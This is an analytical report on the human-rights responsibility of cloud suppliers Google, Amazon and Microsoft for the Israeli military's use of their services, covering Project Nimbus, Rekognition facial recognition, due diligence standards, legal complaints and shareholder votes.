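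Google also maintains that the ministries have agreed to its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found that Google's general terms of service do not cover the deal. Israel may well have accepted the acceptable-use policy, but according to one of Google's own documents, where the company's terms conflict with the government's requirements, the reading "most advantageous to the customer" prevails. When reporters asked shortly after the award whether the companies could ever end the service, a Finance Ministry lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

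Google had foreseen much of this. In early 2021, a few months before it won the contract, its staff assessed the deal for senior executives. A New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald first revealed that lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned that Google's cloud could help Israel violate human rights, for example in the West Bank. In the assessment, which The Intercept later obtained, staff predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software and noted that Google could not restrict which services or data the Defense Ministry moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the military. Google nevertheless made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Defense Ministry. It had estimated that an Israeli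 data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from private customers as well as the state.

Any cloud supplier has some technical limits on what it can see, but Google knew before signing that this contract would limit its oversight further. It accepted those terms even though it had already named the abuses this customer was likely to commit. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who read parts of the assessment, told The Intercept that Google knew of the risks but would have "limited ability to identify and ultimately mitigate" them.

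### What a supplier can see

Amazon's version of the defence is that it does not "have visibility into" its customers' workloads. What that statement omits depends on where the customer runs its software. The table shows what is normal for each of the four arrangements described earlier, though a contract can change any of them.

| Where the software runs | What the supplier can normally observe | What it normally cannot observe |
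|---|---|---|
| The army's own servers | Licences sold, support requests and, if the system is connected, some usage totals | The data, the purpose and, on a disconnected system, most day-to-day use |
| Shared commercial cloud | The account holder, the bill, the volume and location of data, which services the customer calls and how often, and support requests | The contents of files, and the purpose unless the customer reveals it |
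| Part of a cloud set aside for one customer | Much the same, but fewer employees may have access to it | Contents and purpose; head office may also not know what staff with security clearances know |
| Sovereign cloud | Billing and total capacity; service-level records if the system is connected and the contract allows it | Contents and purpose, and possibly which unit is doing what; an air-gapped system may report very little |

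A cloud provider can learn more about how a customer uses its services from support requests than from bills. An engineer who helps fix a slow search may need to know what the customer is searching for, and may see samples of the data if the customer shares them.

Nimbus has features of a sovereign cloud because it runs in Israeli data centres under Israeli law, but Amazon still has detailed records of its use. Files that The Intercept obtained list the services that the military and the arms makers use, including dozens of tools for networking, storage and security. They also show that the Defense Ministry bought Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, and that one use was an open-source intelligence project of the army's Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank. One username contained the number 9900, possibly a reference to Unit 9900, which analyses maps and satellite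 images and helped to plan strikes in Gaza.

Amazon's statement is plausible if it means that its staff do not look inside customers' files, but wrong if it means that Amazon doesn't know what it is selling to whom. Records of those sales are the sort of evidence Microsoft used to reach its finding in September 2025 without opening any files. They reveal little about a customer who only rents storage, but a good deal about the purpose of one who buys face recognition.

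Google's documents describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, set up to receive information from the state that they are not allowed to share with the rest of the company. This may make Google's position worse in one respect, although security clearances may also have kept staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary from sharing information with the parent company.

### The photographs sent to Amazon

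On 16 November 2026 the Guardian published an investigation by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham that directly tests Amazon's defence. It draws on leaked documents and military sources, and is summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. In early 2024 an army department known as Rolling Stone moved 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, the department told Amazon it intended to use Rekognition for facial recognition. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) attributes this notice to the leaked documents, which makes it stronger evidence than an unnamed source's recollection.

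Rolling Stone's database covers millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Guardian* (2026), it contains personal details, identity-card photographs, and information on relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings. During the ground invasion, soldiers photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza and used facial recognition to identify them and pick out suspects. The reporters could not establish whether these pictures were among the 3.5 million.

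Accounts also differ on how far the army used the tool. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army used Rekognition early in the war to identify both hostages and suspected militants. In *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, a critique for the pro-Israel media monitor HonestReporting, Truzman (2026) says the Guardian linked Rekognition to the search for hostages but mentioned only "facial recognition technology" in general for suspects. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a digest of a Haaretz report, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. These accounts could all be right if the hostage search was separate from the project with the 3.5 million photographs. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents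 do not show whether Rekognition determined any particular arrest or detention, or whether people checked its results.

Amazon's Rekognition software compares two faces and returns a similarity score, but Amazon warns that even a score of 99 per cent does not guarantee a match. For public-safety work, it recommends a threshold of at least 99 per cent and human review. If, at a given threshold, the software wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons, a single search of 3.5 million photographs would return three or four wrong people on average. The harm may be small if an analyst treats these matches as leads to check, but a soldier at a checkpoint who treats them as proof will detain innocent people. Truzman points out that the errors the Guardian cited, in which facial recognition wrongly flagged civilians in Gaza as militants, came from a different programme. The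 army built that programme on software from the Israeli company Corsight and used it alongside Google Photos.

Amazon replied that it has no "visibility" into customers' workloads and does not discuss customers without their consent. It also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, and described their visits as routine customer meetings. The military said it does not comment on services related to operational needs.

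Amazon's defence partly fails if the customer has told the company what a workload is for, because the company then doesn't need to look inside the workload to find out.

If the documents are accurate, someone at Amazon knew which army department was the customer and which service it planned to use to identify faces. That is enough to prompt questions about whose faces they were, under what authority the army held the pictures, and whether people would check the matches. Amazon's AI policy, at least in its January 2025 version, lets the company ask customers such questions.

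The notice undermines the claim that Amazon could not have known enough to ask questions, but it does not show that Amazon knew of any wrongful detention. "Facial recognition" could mean a search for hostages or a dragnet at checkpoints, and nothing public shows that the army told Amazon which it had in mind. It is also unclear who at Amazon received the notice. A customer may tell an account manager about a large project for a mundane reason, such as raising a usage limit, and the staff responsible for human rights may never hear of it. If Amazon had asked and objected to the answer, the reported Nimbus terms would have barred it from cutting off the service.

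### The case for the state

Israel can make a case for such terms whether or not a particular surveillance programme is justified. An elected government is responsible for defending its population and answers to voters and courts for how it does so. A foreign company answers to shareholders, and its decision may reflect a protest at head office or a newspaper article. It also sees little of the intelligence that would show whether a measure is necessary. The suppliers themselves say they can't see what their customers do, which leaves them poorly placed to judge those customers during a war.

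The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed written after Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, develops the practical side of this argument by considering what else a supplier could turn off, leaving aside the ethics of surveillance. Command systems, maps and encrypted communications run on the same commercial platforms, so brigades could lose the ability to coordinate during a battle. Civilians also depend on these platforms for border control and rocket-warning apps. Data centres in Israel don't solve the problem, because "servers may be local, but the kill switch sits abroad".

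The op-ed assumes that Google and Amazon could enforce their acceptable-use policies under Nimbus, but the leaked terms contradict this. It calls for "ironclad contractual guarantees", which Israel seems to have had since 2021. However, a contract can only penalise a supplier for switching off a service, not physically prevent it, and a company might prefer the penalty to defying a court or government at home. That risk is the better argument for domestic infrastructure, which Israeli officials continue to call for. In November 2026, Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned of the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and stressed the need for independent data centres, The Jerusalem Post reported.

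However, the argument from democracy has a large gap, because most of the people in Rolling Stone's database live in Gaza and the West Bank and cannot vote in Israeli elections. The government's accountability to its voters therefore gives them little protection. The argument from security is stronger, but it supports less than Israel obtained. Fear of sudden blackouts justifies long notice periods, help with moving data, and a guarantee for services such as rocket alerts. It does not obviously justify requiring a supplier to provide face recognition for any use that the customer's own law allows. The only real cut-off so far caused "no damage", according to the Israeli official who spoke to AP, though that was probably because the army had an alternative.

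In a similar dispute in the United States in 2026, the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude. Israel reportedly wrote a similar standard into the Nimbus contract, under which national law is almost the only limit on use. But Anthropic still had its own limits to defend when the dispute began, whereas Google and Amazon had reportedly agreed five years earlier not to enforce theirs.

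## Demands for due diligence from rights groups, investors and scholars, 2024 to December 2026

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company whose customer is fighting a war should carry out closer checks, known as heightened due diligence. A 2022 guide by the UN Development Programme and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explains that a company's business in a war zone affects the conflict even if the company takes no side, so it must study the conflict as well as its own operations. The companies' critics mostly want some part of this process, but they disagree about where it should end.

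### Heightened due diligence for a cloud supplier

Due diligence starts before the contract, with a study of the conflict and the customer. A supplier could ask which units will hold accounts, what data they will upload and under what authority they collected it, and then look for the harms such uses tend to cause. Much of this can be done without secret information. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar at Leiden University, describes several such harms in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. Face recognition makes more false matches in poor light, with movement and at bad angles, all common in Gaza, and officers may accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. Andersin also argues that scanning people at checkpoints they must pass could be coercion that the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids.

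A study is of little use if the company ignores it. Google made AI tools available to the Israeli military even though its consultants had advised against it. Armies can also get some products without negotiating a sale. Andersin cites a New York Times report that Unit 8200 used Google Photos, a consumer service, to identify Palestinians at checkpoints.

A supplier could use the contract to ban particular uses, such as searching a whole population's phone calls, and to require the customer to report any change of purpose. It could reserve the right to suspend service to one unit without cutting off the rest of the government. It could also ask for an independent auditor with a security clearance to inspect files that the supplier's own staff do not open. A large state customer can refuse all of this, and Israel obtained nearly the opposite under the leaked Nimbus terms.

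Once the service is running, the supplier should watch for warning signs, such as an intelligence unit that suddenly stores far more data or starts buying translation. An air-gapped system hides most of these signs, which makes employees a more important source. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing in support of a shareholder proposal, states that Microsoft employees had been raising the risks that journalists later documented since 2024. Weeks after the story about the phone calls, Microsoft fired four workers who had joined protests. The investors think this looks like retaliation. Microsoft may have had ordinary disciplinary grounds, since protesters had entered its president's office, but the firings could discourage other employees from reporting what they know.

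If a warning turns out to be serious, the supplier should use its leverage by demanding an explanation, withholding engineers or new AI features, or refusing to renew the contract until the customer changes its conduct. This works badly when a rival will take the business. Suppliers could agree on common limits, but coordinating their terms of sale may breach competition law.

If leverage fails, the next step is for the supplier to suspend or end the service. It has to consider who else would be hurt, so it should be able to close an intelligence unit's accounts while keeping a hospital's open. It must also decide what happens to the data. If the customer moves the data elsewhere, the surveillance can continue, but if the supplier deletes it, evidence that victims might need could be lost. The supplier could at least preserve its own records of which services the customer used and what the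 customer stored.

A company that contributed to the harm should also help to provide a remedy. If an army recorded people's calls, this might mean telling them, compensating them or cooperating with an investigation. The supplier probably cannot identify those people without opening the files, and the army has little reason to help. Microsoft did not mention remedy in its June 2026 summary. That would be consistent with the Guiding Principles if Microsoft was directly linked to the harm without causing or contributing to it, but Microsoft has not publicly argued this.

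### Which relation to harm fits

None of the suppliers is plausibly *causing* the harm, because soldiers decide whose calls to record and whom to arrest. A company could be causing it if its own engineers ran the searches, but there is no public evidence that any did.

It is harder to tell whether a company contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to it. In its 2017 letter about banks, the UN human rights office listed factors that help: how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to prevent it were.

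A supplier that only stores data is normally directly linked to the harm. The storage can matter a great deal, since Unit 8200 reportedly could not hold a whole population's calls on its own servers. But the same storage could hold tax records, and the supplier may not know which it is storing. Its claim to be only directly linked weakens once it has a credible warning. Microsoft's claim would have been weak if it had done nothing after the Guardian's article of August 2025. Amazon has had a warning since August 2024, when +972 described the intelligence store on AWS, and there is no public sign that it has investigated.

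Adapting a service for an intelligence unit brings a supplier closer to contributing to harm. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, working directly with the unit to tailor Azure to its specifications. A segregated area with extra security, which a bank might also order, does not in itself help anyone listen to calls, but a tool for searching the calls would. On the public evidence, "contributing" still seems the better description of Microsoft's role before September 2025. Microsoft built the area for an intelligence agency and expected to host secret material on a large scale, yet it has not shown that it asked what the material was. Evidence that it had asked, and that the unit had lied, would weaken this conclusion considerably.

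In the Rekognition case, the evidence that Amazon knew is strong, because the army reportedly notified the company, but the evidence of harm is weak, because no public document connects the tool to a particular detention. If Amazon asked no questions and the tool then led to wrongful detentions, Amazon would have contributed to them. Critics could argue that a searchable database of millions of faces itself violates privacy, which would make the lack of a documented link to a detention less important.

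### What rights groups ask for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made one of the more limited demands in a 2024 post, which called on Google and Amazon to disclose how Israel uses their technology so that the public can judge whether the companies keep their own human rights commitments. EFF holds that companies should not be liable merely because a general-purpose technology they sell is misused, but should be if they intentionally provide specific services for abuse or "willfully blind themselves" to how customers use their products.

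According to IHRB, Amnesty International welcomed Microsoft's withdrawal of services but wants the company to review every deal that supplies Israel with surveillance or AI technology, in case any of them contributes to abuses. In autumn 2025, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, EFF and other groups went further in a letter urging Microsoft to end any role its cloud and AI played in grave abuses. Microsoft would have to suspend particular services to do this, but could continue others. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, also welcomed the withdrawal. In *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, it asked Microsoft to cut more of its ties and to redress the harm to Palestinians and to its own employees.

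Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, asks for the most. Her 2025 report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, names Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon. She calls on companies to end business relationships that cause, contribute to or are directly linked to violations against Palestinians, and to pay reparations. She also urges prosecutors to investigate executives. Under the Guiding Principles, by contrast, a company directly linked to violations should try to use its leverage before it considers leaving. Albanese argues that leverage is irrelevant because the International Court of Justice advised in 2024 that Israel's presence in the occupied territory is itself unlawful. Israel rejected her report as legally groundless and defamatory.

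The groups therefore disagree about whether a company should judge the whole military campaign or each use of its products, and better data about its cloud can't settle that. If the whole campaign is criminal, as Albanese holds, reviewing contracts one at a time only delays the company's withdrawal. If some of the army's activities are lawful, such as defending its networks or intercepting rockets, a supplier has to distinguish between uses, so disclosure and review make sense.

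### Legal notices, complaints and enforceable law

A coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a formal notice in December 2025 and a second on 7 December 2026, the evening before its annual meeting. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) gives the coalition's view that there is a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The second notice asks Microsoft to:

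- publish the full factual findings of its review of Unit 8200
- open an independent investigation into all its Israeli government contracts that may contribute to serious violations
- end any services that potentially contribute to them

The coalition complains that Microsoft's response to the first notice lacked urgency and transparency. A notice is only a letter, and no court has tested its claims, but a detailed warning could later make it harder for a company to tell a judge that it didn't know.

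A court could not order Microsoft to follow the UN Guiding Principles themselves. It would need a statute, and the most immediate is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint against Microsoft with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The GDPR covers data that a company processes through its European operations, even when the people concerned live elsewhere, so Palestinians' calls stored on servers in Ireland or the Netherlands could fall under it. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. After Microsoft's June 2026 summary, *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report*, a shareholders' statement from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, still said the complaint "could result in major fines".

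The law is less promising for claimants in the United States. The closest case is *Cisco v. Doe*, in which Falun Gong practitioners accuse the network equipment maker Cisco of building technology that helped China find and torture them. A federal appeals court let their aiding-and-abetting claims proceed in 2023. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the statutes they rely on allow such claims at all, and any similar suit against a cloud company depends on its answer. Claimants would also have to deal with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case under an anti-terrorism statute, in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' group the same service as everyone else. A supplier of ordinary storage could make the same argument, but it would be harder to make for a supplier that had customised its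 service for an intelligence unit.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will probably do little to give the UN standard legal force in this case. EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to limit it to very large companies, postpone compliance until 2029 and drop its common rules on civil liability. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are big enough to fall under it, but the directive is mostly about suppliers. On the customer side it covers only activities such as distributing and transporting a product, so it largely leaves out what an army does with a cloud service it has bought.

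### Shareholder proposals

Investors can press for disclosure without proving a violation. Votes on their proposals are usually advisory, but support from a large minority of shareholders can embarrass a board.

At Microsoft's meeting in December 2025, about 60 shareholders asked for a report on how well the company's due diligence prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. The board opposed the proposal. The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025) quotes the board's reply that Microsoft already had a "longstanding robust human rights due diligence program" in line with UN and OECD standards, and that outsiders had evaluated the program. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025), filed a month before the vote, announced stronger due diligence and a new reporting portal.

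The two main firms that advise shareholders on voting disagreed about the proposal. GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services supported it, which is rare for a first filing, and that Glass Lewis opposed it. A year earlier, Glass Lewis had backed a different shareholder proposal at Microsoft, on the risks of developing military weapons.

The due diligence proposal failed with 26.34 per cent of the votes, according to Microsoft. PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology* records that an earlier proposal, which asked for an independent report on government and defence customers, received 20.43 per cent. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, called the 2025 result a "decisive rejection" of a political proposal that targeted Israel and was aligned with the boycott movement. JLens is right that most of the controversy was about Israel,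 but the request covered misuse by any customer. A second proposal, about data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with poor human rights records, received 27.48 per cent, which suggests that many investors had a wider concern.

The investors filed again in 2026, led by a Catholic religious order with 55 co-filers. Together they held more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before. The proposal, published by IPJC (2026), repeats the earlier request and adds concerns about US immigration authorities' use of Microsoft's cloud. Investor Advocates for Social Justice called the June 2026 summary a rare example of transparency but "wholly inadequate", and noted that Microsoft had announced most of its measures before the 2025 vote. The group also claims that Azure has supported Rolling Stone, the system behind the photographs later sent to Amazon. If so,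 Microsoft's involvement in the surveillance of Palestinians goes beyond the phone calls it investigated. Shareholders were due to vote on 8 December 2026.

Alphabet faced a similar proposal on 5 June 2026. More than 40 investors, who together managed $1.15 trillion and held about $2.2 billion in Alphabet, backed a request for a report on gaps in the company's oversight of customer and user data. Nolan reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) that Norway's sovereign wealth fund would vote for the proposal against management's wishes. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the coalition, said investors wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its tools and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. According to the proposal, as listed by the investor network PRI, the Nimbus terms appear to conflict with Google's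 acceptable-use policy.

Alphabet's board replied that it already had a layered privacy framework and disclosed a great deal. The proposal received 6.01 per cent of the vote, but the founders' shares distort that figure. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) explains that the company's Class B shares, nearly all held by insiders, carry ten votes each. They make up 6.9 per cent of the shares but 58.9 per cent of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7 per cent of the votes, so the proposal could not pass without the support of at least one of them.

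The Alphabet proposal won 744 million of about 12.4 billion votes. If all 8.4 billion Class B votes went against it, its support among the remaining votes, about 4 billion, was 18.5 per cent. So the founders' control explains why the proposal could not pass, but most of the other votes went against it too. Support was also lower than at Microsoft, where each share has one vote. The Alphabet proposal was about data privacy in general, which may have made it less compelling than one about misuse by customers.

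Amazon's investors had trouble getting their proposals to a vote. Companies can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let them leave a proposal off the ballot. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals on various subjects, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026, the SEC was no longer reviewing such requests, and none of the seven proposals Amazon sought to exclude reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. The SEC has since moved to end federal oversight of these votes, which would leave each company to decide whether its investors may file proposals. Microsoft has agreed to preserve that right through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

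### Should companies police armies?

IHRB thinks they should, at least where their own products are involved. It argues that a company in a conflict should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, and consider leaving if it lacks the leverage to prevent them. By this standard it rates Microsoft well above Palantir, an American data analysis company that openly supports Israel's military. It does not ask Microsoft to leave Israel, and sees no need for Microsoft to end its other business there unless that business risks complicity in international crimes. This position is more demanding than EFF's and much less demanding than Albanese's. But IHRB is rather generous to Microsoft. It presents the departures from the Israeli subsidiary as a firm corrective step, though the company has never given that as the reason for them.

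Berger approaches the question through surveillance law. He builds on a 2018 article by Alan Rozenshtein, who described technology companies as "surveillance intermediaries" that can limit what a government learns by redesigning their products, lobbying, or fighting in court. The standard example is Apple, which refused to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government needed Apple's help and went to court to get it. In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft was already supplying the infrastructure and could withdraw it without a judge's approval. Neither the army nor the people on the recordings had an obvious way to challenge the decision.

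This is why Berger is wary of the check that companies provide, although he values it. He argues that they have a duty not to shut down lawful and justified programmes as well as a duty not to assist abusive ones. The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed was more sceptical and warned about foreign kill switches. But its objection is weak when a company refuses to sell a service in the first place, because an army cannot lose a service in the middle of a battle if it has never relied on it.

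Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions, though he warns that this might lead to hasty restrictions on companies. In Israel's case, federal involvement might also weaken the check, since the United States is the army's main foreign arms supplier. He also proposes that companies publish clear rules on what security agencies may do with their technology, which would be easier to carry out. An army would then know the limits before it moved its data, and a supplier that enforced them would be harder to accuse of inventing rules under pressure.
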